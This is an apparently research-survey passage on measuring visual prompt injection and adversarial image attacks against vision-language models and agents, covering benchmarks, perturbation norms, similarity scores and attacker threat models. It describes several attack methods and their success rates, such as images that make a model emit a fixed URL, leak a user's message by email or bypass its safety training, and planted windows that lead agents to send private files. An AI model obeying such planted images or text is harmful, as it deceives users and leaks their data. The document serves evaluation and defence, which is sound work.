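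Averages over several benchmarks have the same weakness. The overall score in *QuISE* combines 8,558 attacked images, of which 4,662 (54%) come from one collection of model-generated attacks and less than 14% from SCAM's handwritten notes.

Han and colleagues took an approach between the fixed set and the worst case. They tested their slowdown signs, unchanged, on road images they had not used in the search for the wording. This measures the effect of a prepared sign in a scene its maker has not seen, which is the situation most people putting up such a sign would face. The worst case for each image would require a new sign for every view of the road.

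### When the model should read

One of the smaller matching models in SCAM's full results, a ViT-B-32 trained on the CommonPool dataset, scored 90.78% with the handwritten words, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 91.13%. It scored 89.15% with the words painted over, so the handwriting made almost no difference, most likely because the model had never learned to read well enough to be misled. A test that only rewards ignoring text cannot distinguish a model that reads poorly from one that reads the words and correctly disregards them.

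Ignoring text in images would be a serious fault in most products. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) cites studies showing that a dominant share of the questions people with visual impairments ask about pictures of their surroundings require reading. To address this need, the paper introduces TextVQA, a dataset of 45,336 questions that a model can answer only by using text in the image.

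Waseda and colleagues used TextVQA to build RIO-Bench, which tests both abilities on the same scenes. Each image has one question about an object and another about text that belongs to the scene, and the model answers both with and without an added attack. The object question has four answer options, and its attack names an object that is not in the scene. The attack for the text question is a short phrase, written by a language model, that fits the question but contradicts the correct answer, for example "Go" where the scene says "Stop".

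Rules limit how the added text looks and where it can go. The text is 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight strong colours, at a random position that does not overlap any text already in the scene. Phrases that attack text questions must also be placed away from the words that contain the answer. Without these rules, some questions would have become impossible for people as well. The placement rule does not protect objects, so an added word may sometimes cover part of the object that the question is about.

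| Model | Object question, no attack | Object question, misleading word | Text question, no attack | Text question, misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

The attacks lowered these models' scores by between 24 and 41 points on the object questions, but by less than 10 on the text questions. Skill at reading did not protect the models, since Qwen2.5-VL reads much better than LLaVA 1.5 but did slightly worse when a misleading word appeared in a question about an object.

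Waseda and colleagues then trained a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA only on attacked object questions. Its accuracy on such questions rose to 97.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%, apparently because it had learned to ignore writing altogether. The training would have looked like a solution if they had measured only accuracy on attacked object questions.

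Liu and colleagues have since run the attacked object questions on other open models. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 70.1%, close to the 72.4% in the table, which suggests that the benchmark gives fairly repeatable results. The other models did worse. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% with 8 billion parameters and 53.1% with 14 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 44.4% with 4 billion and 48.2% with 12 billion. Increasing a model's size does not reliably make it more robust. The larger InternVL3.5 model did worse than the smaller one, and on SCAM, Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, although the largest LLaVA and Gemma models were clearly the most robust of their families on that benchmark.

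RIO-Bench also has an open-ended version, in which the model has to list the visible objects. The score rewards similarity to the real object's name and subtracts similarity to the attack word. Llama 3.2 Vision's score fell from 57.6 to 13.0. Part of such a drop may come from answers that name both the real object and the attack word. The question asks only for object names, so the model cannot indicate that the attack word is writing in the image. Listing both is a smaller mistake than missing the real object, and a user might consider it a different kind of failure.

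Whether following the text is an error can depend entirely on the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a test in which a picture from one ImageNet category carries the written name of another. The evaluator can ask the model for either category, so answering with the written name is an error only when the question is about the picture. In the paper's separate experiment on typographic attacks, the baseline models had an ImageNet accuracy of 48.31%, and instructing the paper's own model to ignore the text made it more robust.

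In some pictures, text is the best evidence available. A jar of white powder labeled "sugar" probably contains sugar. If somebody has swapped the labels, a model that trusts the label will be wrong, but so will a person who only looks at the jar. To count such answers as failures, an evaluator needs a picture in which something other than the text shows the correct answer, as the clock does in SCAM.

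### When the model acts

When a model controls a browser, a computer or a robot, its actions matter more than how it labels objects. The attack success rate for such a model can refer to several events. For example, an attacker might plant a window on a web page to make an agent send a private file to a stranger. The agent may click on the window, begin the attacker's task by opening the folder with the file, or send the file. Each event is reasonable to count, but their rates can differ widely.

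Suppose that an agent clicks in 60 of 100 runs, starts the attacker's task of sending files in 35 and completes it in 12. A newer agent clicks in 30 runs, starts the task in 25 and completes it in 22. Scoring by clicks would rate the newer agent twice as safe, although it sends the files almost twice as often because it is better at completing what it starts. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any comparison between agents of different ability. A low completion rate may mean that the agent recognised the attack, or that it failed to navigate the folders. In the second case, the protection will disappear as agents improve.

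The event that counts as a success depends on what the attacker wants. If clicking opens a harmful page, the attack succeeds at the click. If the attacker wants a file, a click is only a warning sign, and the evaluator should check whether the file reached its destination instead of relying on the agent's account. Runs in which the agent never saw the attack, for example because it didn't scroll down to the planted window, should be counted separately and left out of the denominator, since they don't show that the agent resisted.

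Evaluators should also score the user's own task, with and without the attack. An agent that abandons the user's booking to deal with a planted window has failed the user even if it never sends the file. Runs without an attack show how often the agent clicks on the wrong thing or loses track of the task anyway.

An agent may meet many hostile pages, and a low rate per page can add up. If each page succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

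$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each page and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty pages. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent that ignores a window once will tend to ignore it again, so the true figure for repeated use of one attack would usually be lower. It would be closer to 64% if the attacker varied the windows.

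Balakrishnan and colleagues present their font-size study as relevant to browser and robot agents, but its success rates count written replies that comply with a request, not unwanted actions. The accompanying prompt also instructed the model to follow the text in the image. An agent's user would normally have asked for something else, such as a booking, so the planted text would have to divert the agent from that task. The 73.8% success rate on Mistral therefore doesn't predict how often an agent built on Mistral would follow instructions planted in a web page.

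For robots, Han and colleagues score the delay itself. While searching for effective signs, they used the length of the reply as an early indicator and divided the length with the sign by the length without it:

$$r = \frac{L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{base}}}$$

Single sentences in their worked example reached ratios between 4.25 and 5.99. The final tests measure time, which grows roughly in proportion to length. An operator normally sets a maximum reply length, which caps the score, and at least one of the selected signs drove a model to that limit. If a robot's usual reply has 100 tokens, no sign can produce a ratio above 10 with a maximum of 1,000 tokens, or above 3 with a maximum of 300.

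A ratio also leaves out how much time the robot had. A fivefold delay lengthens a 0.2-second reply to 1 second and a 4-second reply to 20 seconds. A robot that has two seconds to brake can tolerate the first delay, but in the second case it was too slow even without the sign. The share of decisions that arrive after the deadline, measured with and without the sign, would reflect the harm better than the ratio does.

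## Can both kinds of attack be put on one scale?

Attack success rates would be easier to compare if one number measured the size of each change to the image. A norm seems suited to this because it applies to any two images of the same size, even if they differ only by a sticky note. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. One attacker might move every value by 8/255, while another might replace a square region and, in the extreme case, flip every value in it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

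| Change | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| 7 × 7 square, fully flipped | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |
| 60 × 60 square, fully flipped | 10,800 | 103.9 | 1 |

The ranking of these changes depends on the norm. The whole-image noise is the largest under L0, altering about a thousand times as many values as the small square. It is the smallest under L∞, and the two squares tie because this norm ignores area. Under L2, the noise and the small square are nearly equal, while the large square's norm is more than eight times theirs, although it covers only 7% of the pixels.

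Under L2, a strong change to a small area can be as long as a weak change to the whole image. Moving a share $f$ of the $n$ values by $c$ each gives a length of $c\sqrt{fn}$. A change across the full range ($c = 1$) is therefore as long as whole-image noise of strength ε when $f = \varepsilon^2$. For an ε of 8/255, this share is about 0.1% of the image, or 49 pixels. Doubling ε to 16/255 quadruples the area, to a 14 × 14 square, and noise as long as the 60 × 60 patch would need an ε of about 68/255. The patch lengths are maximums. On a uniformly mid-grey image, for example, no value can move by more than half the range, so the 60 × 60 patch has a length of at most 52.

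### Norms and what people see

A norm is a poor common scale for the two kinds of attack because it does not always track what people notice. Brightening every pixel value by 8/255 makes a photograph slightly lighter. Randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 gives a change with the same L2 norm but produces grain, which is more visible on a clear sky than in foliage. A black 7 × 7 square on a white wall has almost the same L2 norm and looks like a speck of dirt.

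A change can also have a large norm yet escape notice. Suppose the left half of an image is black, the right half is white, and the boundary moves by one pixel. This flips 672 values, which gives an L∞ of 1 and an L2 of 25.9, more than twice the L2 of the noise. If the image instead has one-pixel-wide black and white stripes, shifting them by one pixel flips every value. That is the largest change possible under all three norms, yet the picture looks the same.

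*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on differences that people only just notice. A measure that matched perception would give all such differences about the same size, but neither the pixel norms nor norms computed inside a neural network did so. The closest match was the 3-norm, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^3)^{1/3}$, though its values still varied a lot. The 3-norm gives large individual changes more weight than L2 does. In the example above, it is 1.7 for the noise and 5.3 for the 7 × 7 square, so the two are no longer equal. The experiment can't confirm that ratio, because it concerned barely noticeable changes and a fully flipped square is much easier to notice.

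Viewers also tolerate some large changes much better than others. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measures how often people preferred an attacked image, with 0.5 as the ideal score for the attacker. Ordinary gradient-based noise scored 0.497, but only 0.332 when it grew to an average L∞ of about 0.35, or 88 of 255 levels. The paper's own attacks, which alter colours or textures, also reached large norms, but their scores fell only from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406, and neither drop was statistically significant. These scores don't measure detection, since someone may like a recoloured photograph and still see that the colours are wrong.

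A different problem with small norms is that the change may alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested norm-limited changes to handwritten digits that were meant to change what people saw but not the model's answer. The researchers generated 100 such images for L0 and 100 for L∞, added some made by hand, and showed them to 40 people. On the images that changed people's answers, models more robust to ordinary perturbations tended to agree with people less often. Such a model may fail to respond to a change that matters, and a test that keeps the original label would count this as robustness.

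### Why similarity scores favour small edits

Many papers add a similarity score that is meant to follow perception more closely than a norm. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. For a pair of corresponding windows $a$ and $b$, it uses their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

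The constants, usually 0.01² and 0.03² for pixel values between 0 and 1, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the whole picture's score is the average over all windows.

Unlike L2, SSIM depends on what surrounds a change. Random noise of ±8/255, which has a variance of about 0.00098, lowers SSIM to about 0.48 in a window of perfectly flat sky, but only to about 0.99 in foliage with a variance of 0.04.

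Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a neural network trained on images. It compares the activations at each position in several layers and averages the weighted differences. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like the original. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a greater difference.

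*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for written text and for dense noise. Its attack, CrossMPI, perturbs an image so that a model carries out a different task from the one in the user's prompt. The perturbation budget averages 16/255 and is larger for the important parts of the image. The paper compares CrossMPI with ATPI, which inserts a written instruction and adjusts its colour, size and position.

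On MSCOCO photographs, with all scores multiplied by 100, ATPI has an SSIM of 99.4 and an LPIPS of 1.5, while CrossMPI has 73.1 and 18.4. By these measures, ATPI's written instruction is almost undetectable and CrossMPI's noise is a substantial distortion. Yang and colleagues disagree, pointing out that users can see the text and attributing ATPI's scores to its leaving most of the image unchanged.

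The cause is the averaging. If an edit affects a share $f$ of the windows and the similarity there falls to $s$, the score for the whole image is

$$1 - f\,(1-s)$$

A 60 × 60 patch with no resemblance to what it covers ($s = 0$) would leave an SSIM of about 0.93, or slightly less because some windows straddle its edges. That is far above CrossMPI's 0.73, even if the patch is a bright square in the middle of a face. LPIPS also averages over positions, although an edit can affect a wider area in its deeper layers, where each activation depends on more of the image. Reporting the worst window as well as the average would remove much of the advantage that averaging gives a small patch.

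Yang and colleagues report no test with viewers, so it is unclear how legible ATPI's text was. An SSIM of 99.4 out of 100 means that the image changed little overall. If similarity fell to zero in the affected windows, they would make up 0.6% of the image, or 3% if it fell only to 80. The example instruction has more than a dozen words, so the writing must have been small, faint or both. *AgentTypo* (2025), which introduced ATPI, includes a term in the optimisation that makes the text harder for people to detect, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they kept it.

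ATPI, the attack with nearly perfect similarity scores, hardly ever worked in their main comparison. Its average success rate over all three datasets is 1.58% in the table and 4.41% in the text, compared with 66.36% for CrossMPI. On MSCOCO it never succeeded against any of the six models, even though the prompt included a request to describe any text in the image. The models either could not read the instruction or read it and did not follow it.

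The scores are more useful for comparing one kind of noise with another. An attack that pushed the image's embedding towards that of a sheep had an SSIM of 53.5 on MSCOCO, and its pictures contained visible sheep-like patterns. But even here, two measures can give opposite rankings. Of two older noise attacks on ImageNet, the first has the better SSIM (65.5 against 56.7), while the second has the better LPIPS (39.4 against 43.2, where lower is better). CrossMPI's images on MSCOCO score 73.1 on SSIM but 98.8 on HaarPSI, another similarity score, so reporting only one measure can make the same images look heavily altered or almost untouched.

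### Contrast and size as a scale for text

For written instructions, readability is a more sensible measure. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests images with text at the top meant to make a model call a tool. At the highest contrast, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It never succeeded on either when the text's background nearly matched the colour of the page. With type 8 pixels high, the success rate was 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5, compared with 47% on both at the default size, which fits the text on one line.

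For these two models, making the text harder for people to notice would also have weakened the attack. However, the effect of font size on the attack's success differs between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction 65% to 88% of the time at the fixed font sizes tested, most often with 14-pixel type.

Readability alone doesn't determine success, either. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two versions of an attack with the same font colour, position and brightness offset. A measure of visibility would give them almost the same score, but one succeeded 41% of the time and the other, called "object-aware", succeeded 64% of the time.

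### One model, one goal and three limits

A more direct way to compare the two kinds of attack is to change only the limit on the edit and keep the model, the attacker's knowledge and the goal the same. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Image Hijacks*, with full access to a LLaVA model that combines a CLIP encoder with the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. In their main test, they looked for an image that would make the model reply with one fixed sentence, whatever the user asked.

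They used projected gradient descent to make that sentence more likely across 52,000 user instructions, then rounded the pixel values to whole numbers. For the final score, they used 1,000 other instructions and counted a success only if the reply matched the sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end. They required an exact match because the sentence contained a web address, and an attacker couldn't use a garbled one.

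The noise had to stay within an L∞ budget. The patches had no limit on their pixel values and either stayed in one place or appeared at a random position each time. The table also includes a second goal, which is to make the model copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. The images are 224 × 224 pixels, as in the arithmetic above, so each limit determines the greatest possible L2 length.

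| Limit on the edit | Share of pixels | Greatest possible L2 | Fixed sentence | Leaked message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 2/255 | 100% | 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, 4/255 | 100% | 6.1 | 94% | 80% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 100% | 12.2 | 99% | 73% |
| Noise, 16/255 | 100% | 24.3 | 99% | 90% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 69 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 7% | 104 | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide | 13% | 139 | 100% | 79% |
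| Moving patch, 120 pixels wide | 29% | 208 | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide | 51% | 277 | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide | 80% | 346 | 99% | 36% |

For the fixed sentence, each type of attack goes from complete failure to almost complete success within one step of its own scale. The threshold is between 2/255 and 4/255 for noise, between 40 and 60 pixels for a fixed patch, and between 120 and 160 pixels for a moving one. No norm gives these thresholds similar values. At the threshold, the maximum L2 length is between 3 and 6 for noise and between 69 and 104 for the fixed patch. The L2 length of the real patches was probably below the maximum, but even half the maximum would be several times the length of the noise. Under L0 the noise is larger than the fixed patch, because it changes every value and the patch changes only 7% of them.

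The two kinds of attack could then be compared by their success rates. On this model, noise of 4/255 produces the sentence 94% of the time, and a fixed patch 60 pixels wide does so 95% of the time. But which sizes match depends on the goal. For leaking the message, the same noise succeeds 80% of the time and the same patch only 4%. The patch needs to be 80 pixels wide, with nearly twice the area, to reach 79%. Bailey and colleagues suggest that this goal is harder because the model has to reproduce a template exactly and also fill in the right text.

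The noise budget an attack needs also depends on its goal. Bailey and colleagues needed much larger budgets to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. In a test of only 20 questions, 5% of answers (a single answer) fitted the false claim at 8/255, compared with 40% at 32/255 and 70% at 64/255.

The thresholds also depend on how well the search finds working images. Leaking the message worked less often at 8/255 than at 4/255, which suggests that the search was weak and may also have missed working images at 2/255 or with the 40-pixel patch. The drop was larger for attacks meant to override the model's safety training, which succeeded 92% of the time at 8/255 but only 64% without any limit. Bailey and colleagues found that some images made the model agree to the request and then stop, which they counted as a failure.

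Most of this work used one starting picture, of the Eiffel Tower. To check whether the picture mattered, they computed message-leaking noise of 32/255 for five random ImageNet photographs, each with a different template, and succeeded 90% of the time on average. Changing the model mattered much more. An image computed jointly for LLaVA and a second model made them produce the sentence 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but it never worked on a third model. An equivalence between noise and patches that holds for an attacker with the model's weights may therefore be meaningless for one without them.

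### When an optimised patch turns into writing

The noise and the fixed patches had no readable content, but many of the moving patches contained words from the target sentence, such as "guide" and "download". The largest also contained a downward arrow and what looks like the Windows logo. The search was not designed to produce legible text. It followed the gradient of the same loss as before, and the only difference was that the patch's position was random.

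Bailey and colleagues hypothesize that a patch that always stays in one place can exploit quirks in how the model processes that part of the image. If the patch moves, the search has to find features that mean the same to the model wherever they appear, such as written words. This is plausible because the encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide, so moving a patch by a few pixels divides its pattern between the squares differently. A pattern that depends on one exact division would stop working, but a large letter would still be readable.

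The moving patches were also very resistant to two simple defences: adding random noise to the image and compressing it as a JPEG. JPEG compression discards fine detail first, so it affects large shapes less than pixel-level patterns. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the visible words and objects drive the model's behaviour, which would explain why the attack still works after defences that leave the words readable.

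However, Bailey and colleagues didn't test this by erasing the words. The moving patches that worked were also much larger than the fixed ones, covering at least half of the image, so their size may account for some of the resistance. Noise with a larger ε survived better too, which suggests that the strength of a change matters as well as its content. They call these tests preliminary and ran them on a small set of instructions.

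Classifying an attack by how it was made can therefore be misleading. A moving patch starts as an optimised pattern and can end up as a typographic attack. Gradient-based noise can also turn into a picture, as with the sheep-like patterns on MSCOCO.

### Patches and text with a perturbation budget

Some attacks stay within both kinds of limit. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 49 tiles and change at most four, with an ε of 16/255 in most experiments. The attacker sees only the model's text output. The method first blacks out one tile at a time to find which ones affect the reply most, then optimises noise in those tiles.

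Most of the attack's effect comes from the noise. On MSCOCO, blacking out the chosen tiles gave BLIP-2's replies a similarity of 0.463 to the attacker's target, compared with 0.841 for optimised noise. Ai and colleagues also report that noise over the whole image performed worse than their tiles at 16/255, and that it needed 64/255 to perform about as well, which made it conspicuous. They conclude that the tiles are less perceptible.

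The size of the tiles' advantage depends on what the budget limits. The paper states an ε of 16/255 but also says that noise replaces the original content of each tile. If every value has to stay within 16/255 of the original, the noise in four tiles of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of at most 7.0. If the noise can take any value, its length can reach 110.9. The whole-image noise used for comparison, at 64/255, can reach 97.4. The maximum length for the tiles is therefore either about 14 times smaller than for the whole-image noise or slightly larger. Ai and colleagues support their claim about perceptibility with example images and an argument about area, but report no test with viewers alongside this comparison.

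In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply a perturbation budget to text written in an image. They place the attacker's text in the centre of the image by making the pixels inside the letters lighter or darker by exactly ε. An optimiser adjusts the text's size and angle, and the method adds noise, also limited to ε. The faint text had little effect alone unless someone asked the model whether the image contained any text. The noise makes the model more likely to respond to the text's meaning.

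Ding and colleagues define the attack as invisible if no value changes by more than ε. This definition treats a coherent shape like scattered noise. At a common budget of 16/255, large letters on a plain mid-grey background would be 16 levels lighter than their surroundings, and most people with normal eyesight could probably read them. On a busy background they might disappear. If the text and the noise are added together, a pixel inside a letter can change by up to 2ε, which would exceed the definition's limit. These objections are about the definition, and only a test with viewers could show how visible the finished images are.

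The paper also says, incorrectly, that *Image Hijacks* found no effective way to force a specific sentence under an L∞ budget. On the model they had attacked, Bailey and colleagues succeeded 94% of the time at 4/255 and failed only at 1/255 and 2/255. They could not transfer the attack to another model, which is the harder problem that Ding and colleagues set out to solve.

### Text that people can read and models cannot

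All the measures discussed so far put visibility on a single scale, but DecoyBench shows that a person and a model may not see the same things in a picture. In this collection of images, İncidelen and colleagues laid sharply outlined text over softly shaded text. Ten people transcribed the images, two for each fifth of the collection. At 512 × 512 pixels, they read the outlined text without error in 99.7% of the images, the shaded text in 96.3%, and both in 96.0%.

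None of the six models transcribed more than 1% of the shaded texts correctly at that size, even when the prompt stated that there were two texts, explained how each was drawn, and asked the models to imagine the image blurred. These instructions led most models to report a second text more often, but it was usually unrelated to the shaded one. Sometimes a model got a few letters right and seemed to guess the rest, so it had received at least part of the signal.

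At 64 × 64 pixels, where the outlines disappear, people read the shaded text 98.7% of the time and the models read it 93.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. The models can therefore read soft shading, and İncidelen and colleagues think the models may prioritize sharp detail when both are present. The researchers did not test either text alone at full size, so the models might miss the large, soft letters even without the outlines.

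This difference can't be captured by any distance between two image files, because it depends on who is looking and at what size. Software often shrinks an image before passing it to a model. With a picture like these, the model could read only the shaded text while the user sees both in the original.

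## Who has to be deceived, and what then counts as success

A conspicuous change hinders an attacker only if someone who sees it can spoil the attack. A user who notices an odd texture in a photograph may distrust what the model reports about it. If a model orders office supplies overnight without supervision, nobody is there to notice such a change. The observer is the person or system whose view of the input limits the attacker. Because the observer differs between situations, the appropriate threat model does too.

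### Five rules for what an attacker may submit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by the inputs they can submit. Its five rules differ in who chooses the starting input and what conditions the final input must meet.

| Rule | Starting point | What must be true of the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | An ordinary input, drawn at random | No person can tell it from the original | None that they found compelling |
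| Content-preserving | An ordinary input, drawn at random | The original content is still clear | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | The attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | A television advertisement that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | The attacker's choice | It delivers a certain kind of content | Email spam |
| Unconstrained | The attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

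In the boxing example, the attacker streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and has to get the stream past software that looks for copies. Cropping the picture, adding a wide border or filming a television screen may be enough. The viewers can see these changes but don't mind, because they want to watch the match. Gilmer and colleagues apply the same rule to an attacker who posts compromising pictures of someone to harass them. Those viewers neither help nor oppose the attacker, but they have to be able to recognise the victim for the harassment to work.

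Spammers have more freedom because they need to deliver an advertisement, but not any particular message. They can compose an image from scratch, in which case no original exists against which to measure a perturbation.

Adding or removing an observer can change which rule applies. Suppose a building's cameras look for the faces of people the owner has banned, while guards who don't know those faces watch for suspicious behaviour. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face, which makes this a non-suspicious attack. Without the guards, the visitor could wear anything that confuses the cameras, and the attack would be unconstrained. The voice assistant example is likewise a non-suspicious attack only if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the order aloud.

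A perturbation budget comes closest to the indistinguishable rule, although a norm poorly predicts what people notice. Visible manipulations fall under the other four rules. For example, the sticky note beside the clock is content-preserving because the clock is still clearly visible.

### The stop sign that somebody knocked over

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. They grant that subtlety often helps, since a subtle attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer. But an attacker who fails with an indistinguishable change can try a more visible one or start from a different image, so a limit to indistinguishable changes describes the attacker's preference rather than their abilities. Well over fifty papers on defences nevertheless used much the same rules, which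 let the attacker change a randomly chosen input only within a norm limit.

Those papers seldom mention a real situation that would justify the rules, and when they do, it is perhaps most often an altered road sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern for it, but this takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual model. They could also put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so the designers of such cars have to handle missing signs anyway. A car that can handle a missing sign is also less likely to crash because of an altered one.

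Another example in the literature is a cheque with subtle changes that make a bank's software read a larger amount. If a bank teller later compares the image with the transaction, the mismatch will reveal the fraud, and an ordinary forgery might go undetected for longer. In both examples the attacker has an easier or better option than small perturbations.

The easiest attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a model mislabels 5% of ordinary images, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average. People did something like this for fun with a phone app that identifies hot dogs, and fooled it with pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone, among other things. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they make the model slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

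Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the max-norm limit and co-authored the critique, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them and use them on several models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended models with a single step, even though the images it produces are a tiny share of all possible images. For an attacker who can compute gradients, this is far more convenient than waiting for an ordinary image that the model happens to misclassify.

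Whether real attackers compute gradients is a separate question. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) relays the conclusion of Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry and could not identify any attacker who did. This is only moderate support for the critique, because victims tend not to report subtle attacks that succeed, and the search took place before chatbots that read images were widely used.

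### What a budget can establish

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial examples, and only one requires a plausible attacker. One of the other two is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a search for inputs that cause the failure may find one quickly. If a strong search finds nothing, random noise is unlikely to cause a failure either. The other reason is to compare models with people. A model may match people on ordinary photographs yet do no better than guessing after changes that would not affect a person's answer.

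The critique does not undermine these two reasons, because Gilmer and colleagues aimed it at work that claims to improve security. They report that Goodfellow and colleagues intended norm limits as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

Fixed limits also make results comparable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that public leaderboards, which tested every model against the same predefined attacks, made robustness evaluations more reliable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the norm limit as a basis for comparison and describe robustness within it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

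The claim that it is necessary rests on a simple argument. Suppose an attacker may submit any image file in which a clock is still clearly recognisable. Tiny changes to a photograph of a clock are among the options, so a model that fails under tiny changes also fails under this looser rule. In symbols, if the budget's set $\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)$ lies inside the attacker's real set $\mathcal{A}(x)$, then

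$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x') = y\big] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon}(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x') = y\big]$$

The argument assumes that the attacker can set individual pixel values and knows enough about the model to find the harmful ones. An attacker with only a pen and a sticky note can do neither. The small matching model that SCAM's handwriting barely affected would very likely fail, like other undefended models, against white-box noise of a few levels. Carlini and colleagues' view that a model without norm robustness will almost certainly lack more realistic kinds of robustness is therefore well founded for attackers who upload files, but it needs to be tested for attackers who can only add handwriting to a scene.

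To show that robustness within a budget is not sufficient, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which Mądry and colleagues had trained for an L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least a short distance from the strokes, so people could still read the digit. All of these attacks succeeded. They also tried drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle. This required no access to the model's weights and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

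A result within a perturbation budget can therefore show that a model fails under changes that should not matter, or that one model withstands such changes better than another. It can't show that the model is safe from an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible, or that any attacker would choose to use small perturbations.

### A picture that the user and the model both see

In 2018, most of the systems in this debate returned labels. People now ask chatbots whether a news photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe, and they assume the chatbot sees the same picture they do. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that this assumption gives attackers a reason to hide their changes. If an altered picture makes the model perceive something else, the model misleads the user even when it honestly reports what it perceives,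 and the user has no reason to be suspicious as long as the picture looks normal.

One attack altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that its embedding resembled that of a prenatal supplement. ChatGPT then told the user that the pictured product was generally safe to take during pregnancy. A visible label with the supplement's name might have misled the model too, but the user could have read it and wondered why it was there. Posting the false claim without the model would have been easier still, but the attacker wanted the claim to carry the model's authority.

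An attack of this kind succeeds only if it meets two conditions. The first, the behavioural goal, is that the model's response serves the attacker, for example by spreading a false claim or accepting a request it should refuse. The second, the observer constraint, is that some external observer cannot distinguish the conversation from a reference the attacker has chosen. In the medicine example, the reference is an ordinary conversation about an ordinary photograph.

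Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can show one picture to the user and a different one to the model, to separate what the attacker wants from what a perturbation can achieve. This attacker still could not make a chatbot with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But the attacker could show the user a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, show the model a portrait of Musk, and ask who it is. The model would correctly name the man in the portrait, and the user would draw the wrong conclusion. This attack works only if the attacker also controls the question.

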